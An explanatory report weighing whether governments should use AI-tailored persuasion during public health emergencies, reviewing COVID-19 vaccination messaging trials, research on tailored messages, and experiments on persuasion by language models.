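# Should governments use AI-tailored persuasion to secure compliance in public health emergencies?

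## What AI-tailored persuasion by a health authority involves

In AI-tailored persuasion, a health authority uses artificial intelligence to tailor its messages to individual people, or to converse with them one at a time, so that more of them follow its advice. During an epidemic, that advice might be to get vaccinated, isolate when ill or keep a distance from others. Authorities have long tried to persuade people through posters, broadcasts and letters, and good family doctors have always fitted their arguments to the patient. But a doctor can see only so many patients in a day, while software can write a different message for each of a million people overnight. How much tailored messages would add to ordinary ones is a separate question from whether a government may use them.

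### Persuasion, compliance and tailoring

Persuasion here means trying to change what people believe, intend or do by communicating with them, while leaving the choice to them. Fines for refusing a vaccine and cash payments for accepting one are not persuasion. Compliance means doing what the authority asks, for whatever reason. A care worker who gets the vaccine so that her manager will stop asking has complied without being convinced, and the vaccination register records her the same way as a colleague who weighed the evidence and agreed. Researchers also distinguish intention, which is what people say they will do, from uptake, which is what records or later reports show they did.

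A health department that sends one message to every adult over 65 in a district is targeting. Tailoring goes further and fits the message to one person's concerns, history or traits. *The State of Digital Interventions for Demand Generation*, a review of health messaging in low- and middle-income countries, uses "tailoring" for anything from inserting a client's name to using a stored record to change the content as the client's needs change. Many papers call the same thing "personalization". Researchers who separate the two terms disagree on how they differ. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* distinguishes tailoring by its use of decision rules, which match the information collected about a user to the general characteristics of groups.

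*Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum*, a paper on sun protection for people with a rare skin disease, quotes an older, stricter definition by Kreuter, Strecher and Glassman. Under this definition, the information must be based on characteristics unique to the person, relate to the outcome in question and come from "an individual assessment". The assessment was often an interview or a questionnaire, so recipients knew they had been asked about themselves. A system that guesses a person's traits from data collected elsewhere may satisfy the wording, but the recipient no longer knows that an assessment took place.

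A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which word is likely to come next. It writes letters and conversational replies by repeatedly predicting a word and adding it to the text. Older tailoring programs could only pick from paragraphs that staff had written and approved, so a person who reported a fear of needles received the paragraph on needles. A language model writes each message from scratch, so it can fit the message much more closely to the person, but no one has read the message before the model produces it.

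### When an outbreak is legally an emergency

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries and give the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) the power to decide whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The outbreak must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through international spread, and call for international coordination. The June 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". They entered into force on 19 September 2025 (Munoz Tellez, 2025, *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*) and apply to 182 of the 196 countries (WHO, *International Health Regulations* page).

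The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amendments, which define a pandemic emergency as an international emergency caused by a communicable disease. The disease must do, or be at high risk of doing, all of the following: spread widely to and within several states, exceed the capacity of their health systems, and cause substantial social or economic disruption. The emergency must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and whole societies.

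An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda showed the difference between the levels in 2026. On 17 May the Director-General determined that it was an international emergency but not a pandemic one. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the grounds, which included the virus's spread to Kampala by two travellers and the lack of an approved vaccine or treatment. Three days later the Director-General called the pandemic emergency the "new and highest classification" (WHO, 2026). By 17 November the Congo had counted 11,613 confirmed cases, 5,678 of them fatal. The next day the Director-General kept the international emergency in place, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The definition of a pandemic emergency depends on spread, strain and disruption, so a very deadly disease may not meet it.

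Neither level gives a city health department new power over its residents. After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations, which advise governments and lapse after three months unless WHO extends them. Munoz Tellez reads the amendments as giving WHO no new powers, and the Regulations require "full respect for the dignity, human rights and fundamental freedoms of persons". The powers that matter to a city come from domestic law. Campbell (2026), in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, points out that the governor of every US state and territory can declare an emergency and then move funds or suspend laws that impede the response. In principle, the suspended laws could include rules on who may use which data.

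### A city with a million unvaccinated adults

Suppose a city in a respiratory epidemic has a vaccine available, but one million adults have not had it. The health department can reach them by text message. Even a method that gets only 1% of them vaccinated could matter, because that is 10,000 people. The department has four options. A 45-year-old delivery driver who keeps putting off the vaccine would experience each one quite differently.

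The cheapest message a health authority can send is a plain reminder with the address of a clinic, worded the same for everybody. To send it, the authority needs only each person's phone number. A more elaborate message is worth using only if it works better than this reminder.

An opt-in chatbot is an AI program that a person chooses to talk to. The driver taps a link and asks whether the side effects would cost him two days' pay. The program bases its answers on what he types, and he can ask more, change the subject or close the window.

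A declared-data message is one the department tailors to concerns the person has told it about. In the spring, the driver ticked "I cannot take time off work" on a form. The text he now receives includes the clinic's Saturday hours and how often people miss a shift after the injection. He can work out from his answer on the form why he got it.

For an inferred-profile message, the department uses data that the driver or others supplied for different purposes, without telling him. A contractor combines his purchase records, social media activity and benefits file, and a model scores him as anxious and strongly attached to his family. He then receives a text that focuses on a father who brought the virus home, while his neighbour gets one about civic pride. Both texts may be entirely true, but the driver has no way of knowing why he was sent the one about a father.

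### From data to message to measurement

The same kind of system can produce both the declared-data and the inferred-profile messages, using different input data. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) describes one such system, which encourages people to exercise. In each round, the system takes in structured facts about the person's situation, *X*, and some text the person has written, *L*. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, chooses a type of message, *A*, and then writes the message, *M* = *f*(*X*, *L* | *A*), where *f* stands for the model. The system delivers *M*, records a score for the person's response, and adds the situation, message type and score to its data before the next round. The paper treats *f* as a black box because nobody can directly observe how the model gets from the inputs to the message. Staff in the city could therefore read every text the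 driver received without learning why the model chose those words for him.

That cycle goes straight from writing a message to delivering it. A health department would want a check in between, since a wrong sentence about side effects would go out under its name. *Reclassification Is All You Missed* (2026) describes such a check for a system that looks for people who have posted online about genetic variants whose classification may since have changed, and drafts a message to each. A clinician reads 30 of the drafts beside the original posts and marks each one yes or no on six points, including whether it is factual, non-coercive and non-alarming. The clinician can also fail a draft for a safety reason outside the six. The researchers had derived an earlier scoring guide from invented posts, but it was too lenient with real ones and did not capture whether a message suited the poster's circumstances.

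If a reviewer passed every one of 30 randomly chosen messages, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% (at 95% confidence), or 100,000 of the city's million messages. If 3,000 randomly chosen messages all passed, that upper limit would fall to about 0.1%, or 1,000 messages. Reading all million at thirty seconds each would take about 8,300 hours. Fifty people could do that in a month, which is a long time in an epidemic. No one can review the chatbot's replies in advance, because it composes each one while the driver waits.

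After sending the messages, the department has to measure their effect. Some of the million would have gone to a clinic anyway, so it needs a holdout group of people picked at random to receive no message. If 10% would get vaccinated unprompted, chance alone can shift the rate observed in a holdout group of 1,000 by about two percentage points either way, which is enough to hide a one-point effect. With a group of 50,000, the margin shrinks to about a quarter of a point. A holdout group of any size shows only the effect of sending a message instead of none. To learn what the tailoring adds, the department has to send the plain reminder to another random group and compare its vaccination rate with that of the people who got tailored messages.

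The system then sends more of the messages that scored well, so the choice of score matters a great deal. A program that learns from clicks will send more of the messages that people open, which may not be the ones that bring them to a clinic.

### What health authorities do already

Parts of this are in use. During COVID-19, some local health departments in the United States piloted chatbots that answered questions on testing, vaccines and isolation, mainly to reduce the load on their call centres, according to *Transforming Public Health Practice with Artificial Intelligence*. Researchers have also run trials of vaccine chatbots, but there are far fewer accounts of how authorities themselves use AI.

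*The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice* (Harrison, Tatton and colleagues, 2026) reviews reports from January 2020 to July 2025 that were relevant to high-income countries, excluding outbreaks. From 5,400 records in four databases, the review included eight reports: three on chatbots, two on symptom checkers, two on tools for sifting research evidence and one on forecasting demand for services. In slides on the review, Harrison (2026) names the chatbots as WHO's S.A.R.A.H., the Texas nutrition programme's Maya, and CareCall, a voice system that monitors the health of socially isolated people. The symptom checkers dealt with COVID-19 and mpox, so the review did not exclude outbreaks entirely.

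Most of the eight reports did not evaluate effectiveness robustly. Users found one chatbot helpful, but another was ineffective, and the report on it raised the possibility of damage to trust in the organization that developed it. The slides also cover a separate review on alcohol, smoking and inactivity, which found no strong evidence that AI assistance helped and no evidence on large language models. Health departments may be using other tools without publishing reports on them, but a government would still find very few proven systems to copy.

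The nearest thing to a large field test with agencies concerns HIV. In *Living health-promotion campaigns for communities in the United States* (2025), Chan, Jung and colleagues, working with the psychologist Dolores Albarracín, built a system that selects existing social media posts rather than writing new ones. They trained a classifier on 13,314 posts about HIV, of which only 607 were "actionable", meaning roughly that they told readers what to do, how to do it or what others did. The system filtered new posts for relevance to men who have sex with men, then ranked them by actionability and then by likes. One of the researchers checked the top 200 against the recommendations of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. This check would approve a post that recommended condoms together with preventive medication, but reject one that called abstinence the most effective protection.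 The claim about abstinence is not plainly false, so the check enforced official advice as well as accuracy.

In an online experiment, 260 men who have sex with men each rated 36 posts. They found the classifier's choices more actionable, relevant and effective than random HIV posts, and rated the choices that a human had vetted higher still. The field experiment then enrolled 19 health departments and community organizations covering 42 counties. For eight weeks, each received about 30 suggested posts a day, roughly half from the system and half picked at random from the remaining posts, without knowing which were which. The agencies published the system's suggestions 273 times and the random ones 39 times, a sevenfold difference, but random selection is a weak comparison. The system's suggestions had also passed the human check, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the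 classifier and how much from the vetting. The 312 published posts also fell well short of the 760 expected if each agency had published five a week, the minimum the researchers had asked for.

All agencies that enrolled in the same period received the same suggestions, so this was targeting, not tailoring. Chan and colleagues found no reliable difference in the average number of likes, replies and shares between the two kinds of post. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Used for Real-Time Selection of Actionable Messages* reports that the researchers insisted on keeping the human check to avoid harmful content and misinformation. Albarracín told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that an agency would have to train its own staff to do the vetting. She also said the studies "did not test whether a recipient changes behavior". A randomized trial with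 Philadelphia residents was to be the next step.

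## How far messages changed behaviour during COVID-19

During COVID-19, researchers sent vaccination messages to hundreds of thousands of people, and in one trial to more than three million, then looked up who had received a dose. Most were short standard texts in which little varied between recipients except the first name.

### Belief, intention and behaviour

A message can change a person's beliefs about a vaccine but not their intention to get it, or change their intention but not whether they get vaccinated. Many studies measure intention but not vaccination, because an online survey can measure intention in a few minutes.

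In the summer of 2021, Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues told 8,998 adults in the United States and Britain about an invented COVID-19 vaccine with a tiny risk of serious blood clots (*Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, 2022). Adding the words "very low risk" beside the numerical risk raised the share who said they would take the vaccine by 3.0 percentage points. Comparing the risk with that of dying in a road accident raised it by 2.4 points, and doing both raised it by 6.1 points. The changes seem to have raised intentions by making the vaccine look safer. Because the vaccine did not exist, the study could not test whether more people would have got vaccinated.

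*Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* (Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues, 2021) compared people's intentions with their behaviour. Sweden's public health agency matched the study's 8,286 survey participants, who were aged 18 to 49 and had just become eligible for vaccination, to its vaccination records. In the control group, 83.2% said they would get a first dose within 30 days, and 71.6% did. The researchers asked another group to write down the arguments most likely to convince somebody else, in the hope that the writers would persuade themselves. Stated intention was 2.7 points higher in that group than in the control group, and vaccination was 1.3 points higher. The difference in vaccination could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real effect. Its results are consistent with anything from a fall of nearly two points to a rise of about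 four.

*Effect of Targeted Behavioral Science Messages on COVID-19 Vaccination Registration* describes a trial in which a single email to health workers more than doubled registrations within three days, a gain of 3.17 percentage points. Many of those who registered then found no appointments left, and the researchers could not measure how many got the vaccine.

### What a text reminder added

The best-known trials took place at UCLA Health, a large Los Angeles health system that invited its patients for vaccination in early 2021 as they became eligible. Dai, Saccardo and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, texted a random four-fifths of 93,354 patients the day after their invitation. The basic text addressed patients by first name, said they could get the vaccine at UCLA Health, and linked to the booking page. Among patients who got no text, 13.89%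 had a first dose at UCLA Health within four weeks. A text raised that by 3.57 percentage points. In a second trial a week later, on 67,092 patients who had still not booked, a text added 1.06 points to a rate of 6.16% among those not texted.

Both figures count only doses given at UCLA Health, the place the text linked to. A patient who would have gone to a pharmacy but followed the link instead counts as a success, although the text produced no extra vaccination. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), from the same team, addresses this problem by comparing several ways of counting in the first trial's full sample of 187,134 patients, including those who enrolled after the original cut-off date.

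| Outcome | Holdout group | Gain from the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Dose at UCLA Health within 4 weeks | 10.6% | 2.8 points |
| Dose at UCLA Health within 8 weeks | 13.4% | 2.8 points |
| Dose anywhere in California within 4 weeks | 30.2% | 1.0 point |
| Dose anywhere in California within 8 weeks | 38.8% | 0.5 points (could be chance) |

Most of the 2.8 points came from people who would have got vaccinated anyway but went to a different place or went sooner. Going sooner still helps in an epidemic, because a person vaccinated in week three instead of week seven is protected for four more weeks. But a city that counted only the doses at its own clinics would think its reminder was nearly three times as effective as it was.

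Later trials with boosters found similar gains. In autumn 2022, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, assigned patients of the same health system to receive one of 14 texts or none. They analysed 314,824 patients, using vaccination data mostly from California's immunization registry, which covers pharmacies and clinics across the state. Among patients assigned no text, 12.39% got the new booster within four weeks. Thirteen of the 14 texts raised this rate by 0.73 to 1.93 percentage points, and the average gain was 1.13. The most effective text told patients to "claim your dose today" and linked to a single pharmacy chain.

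Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, ran a similar comparison on 3.66 million customers of CVS, an American pharmacy chain. Without a message, 5.09% got a booster at CVS within 30 days, and the eight kinds of message added 1.05 percentage points on average. The best message, which proposed an appointment at the same branch, day of the week and time as the customer's last vaccination, beat the worst by only 0.26 points. The researchers had no records from other providers, so some of the gain may again be people who would otherwise have got a booster elsewhere.

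Doctors get comparable results when they write to their own patients. *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions to Increase Preventive Care Uptake* (2026), a review of studies in older adults, includes a trial in which 21.7% of patients who received no message got a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 23.1% of those sent a standard message from their doctor's practice and 24% of those sent a culturally adapted version.

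*Interventions to Improve Vaccination Uptake Among Adults* (2025), a meta-analysis covering several adult vaccines, is less encouraging. It found a modest benefit from letters and none from message reminders, though the evidence was of low certainty. Small trials could explain part of the disagreement. If 12% of people would get vaccinated anyway, researchers need about 17,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a gain of one percentage point. The big COVID-19 trials had that many, and the best estimate is that a reminder raises vaccination by about one point among people still open to the vaccine. If the city with a million unvaccinated adults paid a cent per text, each extra vaccination would cost about a dollar.

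### Rhode Island and Saudi Arabia

The same kind of text can also have no detectable effect. In May 2021, Nathaniel Rabb and colleagues at Brown University worked with Rhode Island's health department to test texts on more than 140,000 residents who had been eligible for a vaccine for at least four weeks but had not had a dose. Most received one of eight texts, on themes such as safety, protecting the family and the ease of getting a dose. According to Brown University's *For vaccine text-message campaigns, Brown researchers confirm success is all about timing* (2022), 2.2% of those sent the most successful text got vaccinated, compared with 2% of those sent no text, a difference well within chance.

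The Rhode Island and Los Angeles results differ less than they appear to. Rabb's team counted doses given anywhere in Rhode Island. By the same statewide measure, the Los Angeles text added 2.1 points among the original 93,354 patients, not 3.57, and only 1.0 point in the full sample. Los Angeles patients also got their text within days of becoming eligible, when appointments were scarce and a booking link was useful. By May, Rhode Islanders could get the vaccine free at a pharmacy without an appointment, so a link saved them little trouble, and those still unvaccinated were more likely to have decided against it. A text that raised vaccination by the same proportion as in California would have added only about a tenth of a point to Rhode Island's 2%.

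Saudi Arabia's health ministry tested its messages on a more willing group, Saudis who had registered for a vaccine in its app but had never had a dose. *A national nudge study of differently framed messages* (Alhajji, Alzeer and colleagues, 2023) drew 12,000 people at random from the 1.29 million in this group. Five groups each got a differently worded pop-up with a booking link, and a sixth got nothing. One wording told people they were among the few who had registered and not followed through, and another appealed to national pride. Within five days, 18.9% of those who got a pop-up had booked, against 15.5% of the control group. The message about being among the few had the highest booking rate, at 21.0%.

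This does not prove that framing works. The researchers compared each wording with no message, never with a plain reminder, so the link alone might account for most of the gain. They also dropped everyone whose phone had not received the pop-up, which left 5,547 of roughly 10,000 people in the message groups, but they kept all 2,000 controls. People whose app was working and in use may have been more likely to book anyway. The 3.4-point gain is also in bookings only, because the ministry's systems could not confirm who had the injection.

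### Why better arguments added so little

A reminder with a link prompts people who had forgotten about the vaccine and saves them the trouble of finding out where to go, but it doesn't change what they think of the vaccine.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 recipients want the vaccine and half of them get it. A reminder targets the 20 who want it but haven't got it, and if one of them then gets vaccinated, uptake rises by one percentage point. An argument targets the 60 who do not want the vaccine. If it persuades two of them, and they get vaccinated at the same 50% rate, uptake also rises by one point. But an argument can only persuade people who take it in. If it is made in a video that only a fifth of people watch, it reaches 12 of the 60 and must persuade one in six of them to match the reminder.

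Dai and colleagues tested such a video, a two-minute explanation of how well the vaccine worked that also addressed misconceptions found in a survey of Californians. Adding it to the text had no detectable effect on vaccination, and fewer than 21% of recipients chose to watch it. When the researchers tested the messages online, where they could make participants watch, the video did raise interest in getting vaccinated. The "claim your dose" wording made no difference to intentions online but raised vaccination by 1.09 percentage points in the field, so a department that chose between the two using the online results would have picked the less effective message.

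Saccardo and colleagues found much the same in 2022 with texts that didn't require anyone to click on a video. Their three texts corrected misconceptions about how the booster differed from earlier doses, who could have it, and how severe COVID-19 could be. Among 1,774 people online, these texts raised intentions by about 0.4 on a seven-point scale. Among the patients, they did no better than a simple reminder, though the trial could have missed an extra gain of half a percentage point. In the CVS trial, Milkman and colleagues tested a weaker version of the idea by adding a link to facts about boosters and a pharmacist's phone number to one of their reminders. That reminder raised uptake by 0.95 percentage points, against 1.00 for the plain reminder, and the trial was large enough to rule out an advantage of more than about a tenth of a point.

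Newer work has also found no benefit. *Testing Theory-Enhanced Messaging to Promote COVID-19 Vaccination Among Adults* (2025) compared standard public health messages with two alternatives, one using techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy and the other using "inoculation", which warns people about a misleading claim before they meet it. Neither alternative did better than the standard messages on uptake or willingness to be vaccinated. All the participants had already had at least one dose, and most people had made up their minds about the vaccine years before, which is late for inoculation because it depends on reaching people before the misleading claims do.

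Inconvenience was a smaller obstacle than one might expect, at least among people who had been vaccinated before. One of the CVS messages offered a free return taxi ride to the pharmacy and did no better than the plain text message. The 163 behavioural scientists who gave Milkman and colleagues forecasts had expected the ride offer to do best and the ordinary reminders to raise uptake by 64%, about three times the actual figure. For the CVS customers, forgetting seems to have been the bigger obstacle.

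Some evidence points the other way. *Effectiveness of interventions to increase vaccine uptake* (2026) pooled 237 trials with 4.36 million participants, covering the vaccines on the British schedule, and estimated what each component of a programme contributed. For children's vaccines, where the parent decides, decision aids, which help people weigh the options and their consequences, multiplied the odds of vaccination by 2.73. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.14 to 7.06, and a parent considering a routine vaccine is in a different position from an adult in an epidemic. Still, it suggests that fuller information might work where a sentence or two in a text message failed. This matters for the 60 people in 100 in the example above who do not want the vaccine, because a reminder would not change their minds.

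### Paying people

Campos-Mercade and colleagues compared payments with persuasion in Sweden. They offered one group 200 kronor, about 24 dollars, to get a first dose within 30 days. The group's vaccination rate rose by 4.2 percentage points, from a base of 71.6%, and the gain was still there after 50 days. Three exercises meant to persuade, including the one in which people wrote down arguments, together had an estimated effect of 1.2 points, which was statistically uncertain.

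Payments did not increase vaccination everywhere. Saccardo and colleagues' 2025 paper compares the Swedish result with an American trial by Jacobson and colleagues, in which payments of similar size had no detectable effect. Participants in that trial had remained unvaccinated for months after the vaccine became widely available, and only 8% of the control group got it during the study. The review *Use of financial incentives to increase adult vaccination coverage* found larger effects among people who called themselves undecided than among those who refused, although four of its six studies of cash for COVID-19 vaccination measured only intentions. Lotteries had no overall effect, according to *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19*.

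Critics had warned that paying people would make the vaccine look dangerous or weaken their wish to protect others. *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?* found little evidence that payments reduced vaccination. Payments are expensive because the state also pays everyone who would have been vaccinated anyway. Based on the Swedish figures, each additional vaccination costs about $430 in payments, though that money goes to citizens and is not lost to society.

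### Asking people to stay at home

Vaccination takes one visit, but keeping away from other people means giving something up, often for days, and a reminder with a link does not make that easier. *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel* (Breza, Stanford and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest trial of messages about this kind of behaviour, run on Facebook in late 2020. Doctors and nurses used their phones to record 20-second videos asking people to stay at home for the holidays. The ads reached 12 million users before Thanksgiving and 23 million before Christmas.

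The researchers randomly assigned 820 counties in 13 states to high or low intensity, then showed the ads in a randomly chosen 75% of postal areas in high-intensity counties and 25% in low-intensity ones. Phone location data showed that people in high-intensity counties travelled less in the three days before each holiday, by about one percentage point relative to February 2020 levels. The effect compared with no ads may have been about twice as large, because low-intensity counties also saw some ads. On the holidays themselves there was no difference, with about 72% of people leaving home in both groups of counties.

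Breza and colleagues also compared recorded infections in postal areas with and without the ads, over two weeks starting five days after each holiday. Infections were 3.5% lower where the ads had run, with a plausible range from 0.7% to 6.2%. Only the Christmas result was clear on its own. It is a little surprising that such a small change in travel would show up in infections, and the lower end of the range is close to nothing. But the areas with and without ads had not differed before the campaign, and the drop came when one would expect it. If the effect is real, it is a good result for 20-second videos that were the same for everyone in an area.

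### Whom the trials reached

Few of the people in these trials had firmly refused vaccination. Everyone in the two large booster trials had already completed a first course of COVID-19 vaccine, and everyone in the Saudi trial had signed up for one. The patients in the first Los Angeles trial had been eligible for only a short time. Their average age in the original analysis was almost 73, so COVID-19 was a serious danger to many of them. Nearly a third of those who got no text received a dose within four weeks.

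Messages had less effect on people who were less willing to act, in studies that could make the comparison. In the 2025 re-analysis by Saccardo and colleagues, the Los Angeles texts had a larger effect on patients who had recently had a flu vaccine than on those who had not. Patients in Republican-leaning counties, where fewer people intended to get vaccinated, responded little or not at all. The same paper examines 123 earlier trials of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Gains were small in trials where hardly anyone in the control group took the action, largest where about 30% did, and smaller again above that level, presumably because most of the willing were already acting without help.

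Some of the Swedish participants did not intend to get vaccinated within the month, but all the participants had volunteered for a survey panel. The Facebook campaign reached a much broader public, and its effects were similar in Republican and Democratic counties. But after some hostile comments on the Thanksgiving ads, the researchers feared that the ads would provoke resistance in 60 rural counties with strong support for Donald Trump, and they removed those counties before Christmas.

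The Rhode Island trial came closest to testing texts on people who refuse vaccination, because everyone on its list had passed up a free vaccine for at least a month. The texts failed to increase vaccination in this group. Reminders work for people who keep putting off the vaccine, but none of the texts in these trials is likely to change the mind of someone who has decided against it.

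## Whether fitting a message to the person adds anything

Tailored messages might persuade some people who don't respond to a reminder, because people refuse a vaccine for different reasons and one short text can address only one or two of them. But a trial of tailoring has to show that it works better than a plain reminder.

### The choice of comparison

Cappola, Schriver and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Targeted Messaging on Return to In-Person Visits*, studied 11,120 heart and orthopaedic patients who had cancelled appointments early in the pandemic and not rebooked. Of those who got no letter, 11.7% booked a new visit within a month, compared with 13.4% of those who got a standard letter and 15.3% of those who got a tailored one. The gap between the tailored letter and no letter was 3.6 percentage points, but the standard letter accounts for 1.7 of them, which leaves 1.9 for tailoring.

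Even the other 1.9 points may have come from the tailored letter being a better letter overall, rather than from the tailoring. Every tailored letter began by acknowledging patients' fears about safety, but only those for patients aged 65 or over had wording specific to their age. Yet the tailored letter did clearly better than the standard one among younger patients (13.7% against 11.0%), while the difference among older patients could be due to chance. Sending a letter of either kind did not measurably change how many patients came in for an appointment that month.

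The same pattern appears in research on exercise. *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages* (Latimer, Brawley and Bassett, 2010) covers 12 comparisons of tailored messages. Tailoring had a significant effect in all six comparisons where the control group got no message or one unrelated to exercise, but in one of the six where the control group got a generic message about exercise.

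Some researchers compare a tailored message with one that suits somebody else, for example by sending conservatives an appeal to liberal values. This comparison can overstate the benefit of tailoring, because the mismatched message may put people off and so widen the gap between the groups.

### Printed letters and web programmes

Researchers were testing tailored health advice long before language models existed. *The Efficacy of Tailored Interventions* (Lauver, 2002) reviewed 20 studies that compared tailored advice with standard information. People preferred the tailored material, read more of it and remembered more. It was more effective in half of the studies, and the other half had equivocal results.

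*Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pooled 57 studies of printed materials, with 58,454 participants, and found an average correlation of *r* = 0.074 between getting tailored material and changing one's behaviour. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, that would mean a success rate of about 53.7% with tailoring and 46.3% without it. A correlation of this size corresponds to about half a percent of the variation in outcomes between people. In 40 studies of web-based programmes, with 20,180 participants, people who used a tailored programme did better than the control groups by 0.139 standard deviations, equivalent to an *r* of about 0.07, which is about the same as for print.

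These effects are small, but large compared with those of reminders during COVID-19. If 12% of people overall got vaccinated, *r* = 0.074 would mean about 14.4% with tailoring and 9.6% without, a gap of nearly five points. A tailored text seems unlikely to add that much when a reminder adds about one point over no message at all. The 57 studies averaged only about a thousand participants each, and small studies with disappointing results often go unpublished. Some programmes also contacted people several times, and the size of the effect depended on the number of contacts and, again, on what the comparison group received.

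Another kind of fitting, motivational matching, appears to do better. The message appeals to something the recipient wants or values. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and Madzelan (2022), in *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, pooled 702 experimental tests with 206,482 participants and found an average effect of *r* = 0.20. If half of all people responded as intended, that would mean 60% of those who got a matched message and 40% of those who didn't. But the average combines effects on attitudes and intentions with effects on behaviour. The effects were also largest where the alternative message went against people's motivations, where researchers had induced the motivation instead of measuring it, and where the message was matched to the situation instead of to differences between people. None of these conditions applies to a health department that tailors messages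 to its residents' traits and would otherwise send them a plain reminder.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, separated the benefit of a matched message from the harm of a mismatched one. In their first experiment, 689 American adults read messages promoting volunteering. The messages were much less successful when they contained more elements that conflicted with a reader's own motives for volunteering. In the second, 1,101 adults read appeals to liberal or conservative values, and the harm from mismatched appeals was greater than the benefit from matched ones.

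This matters for a department that has to guess who people are. Suppose a matched text gains *g* percentage points over the plain reminder, a mismatched one loses *c*, and the department guesses right with probability *p*. Tailoring helps only if *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, so *p* must exceed *c*/(*c* + *g*). If a mismatch loses two points and a match gains one, the department must guess right for more than two-thirds of residents. At 60% accuracy, it would lose a fifth of a point compared with sending everyone the reminder, or 2,000 vaccinations among a million adults. The two experiments do not give a figure for *c* in an epidemic, but whenever *c* is larger than *g*, the department must guess right more than half the time for tailoring to help.

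The inferred-profile message is the most vulnerable to this problem. If the contractor's model has misjudged the delivery driver, the text about a father who brought the virus home may be worse than no tailoring. A declared-data message relies on the driver's own statement that he cannot take time off. He may have changed jobs since the spring, but then he would just get a text with clinic hours he doesn't need.

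### Personal data in AI persuasion

The first experiments with language models seemed to contradict one another, but they made different comparisons. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people found political messages written by ChatGPT more persuasive when the messages fitted their ideology. They were also willing to give the politician who used those messages about $2 more in every $100 for each standard deviation in how liberal they were. But this experiment compared liberal messages with conservative ones, so the $2 includes any harm from a mismatch. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, compared targeted messages with untargeted ones. The messages GPT-4 wrote using participants' personal data were persuasive, but on the whole no more so than those it wrote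 without the data.

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. In the simplest method of personalization, the researchers put the participant's starting opinion and written explanation of it into the model's instructions. They also trained models on persuasive conversations accompanied by this information and nine further facts, such as age and party. They trained a separate model to choose, from a dozen or more possible replies, the one most likely to persuade that participant. Personal data added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect on average, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 0.64. No method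 added more than one point in any experiment.

Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence had about five times the effect of tailoring its message to the person. Models told to provide information moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

One likely reason the personal data added so little is that people supply such information themselves once they start talking. Someone who disagrees with the model will usually say why, and the model can answer the objection without prior data about them. The 0.43 points therefore measure the value of knowing about a person beforehand, and fitting the replies to what the person says may be worth more. This distinction matters for chatbots that discuss vaccination, because users raise their own concerns.

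Knowing about the reader in advance might matter more for a one-way message, which cannot adjust to the reader's responses. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for tailored messages over generic ones. The experiments tested GPT-4's arguments about immigration on 1,862 Americans and about teachers' political views in the classroom on another 1,819. Some participants read a generic message, some read one tailored to their survey answers, and others had a six-turn conversation. Every approach moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about two points or more, so they may have missed a gain as small as the one Hackenburg and Tappin's team found.

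Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarize each message's main argument in one sentence, and the summaries of the tailored and generic messages largely overlapped. GPT-4 had adapted the wording to the reader without choosing a different argument. If the driver's main worry is losing two days' pay, rewording an argument about protecting the elderly will not do much to persuade him.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes how an apparent benefit of personalization can disappear once researchers add a control group without it. In three political experiments by Lin and colleagues, every participant talked with a chatbot that had access to their political preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalization as the chatbot's most effective strategy. A fourth experiment included people whose chatbot did not use their preferences, and the difference between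 the groups was not significant.

Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier in an invented city. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. For some participants, it explained the arguments in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies, and told them it was doing so. The plain, neutral assistant shifted people's confidence most. Referring to a person's background made the assistant less persuasive, and so did a warm tone with praise and emojis, but combining the two worked about as well as the plain version. People in an epidemic will have more opinions about it than these participants had about an invented flood barrier, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason to avoid mentioning someone's hobbies in a text about a vaccine.

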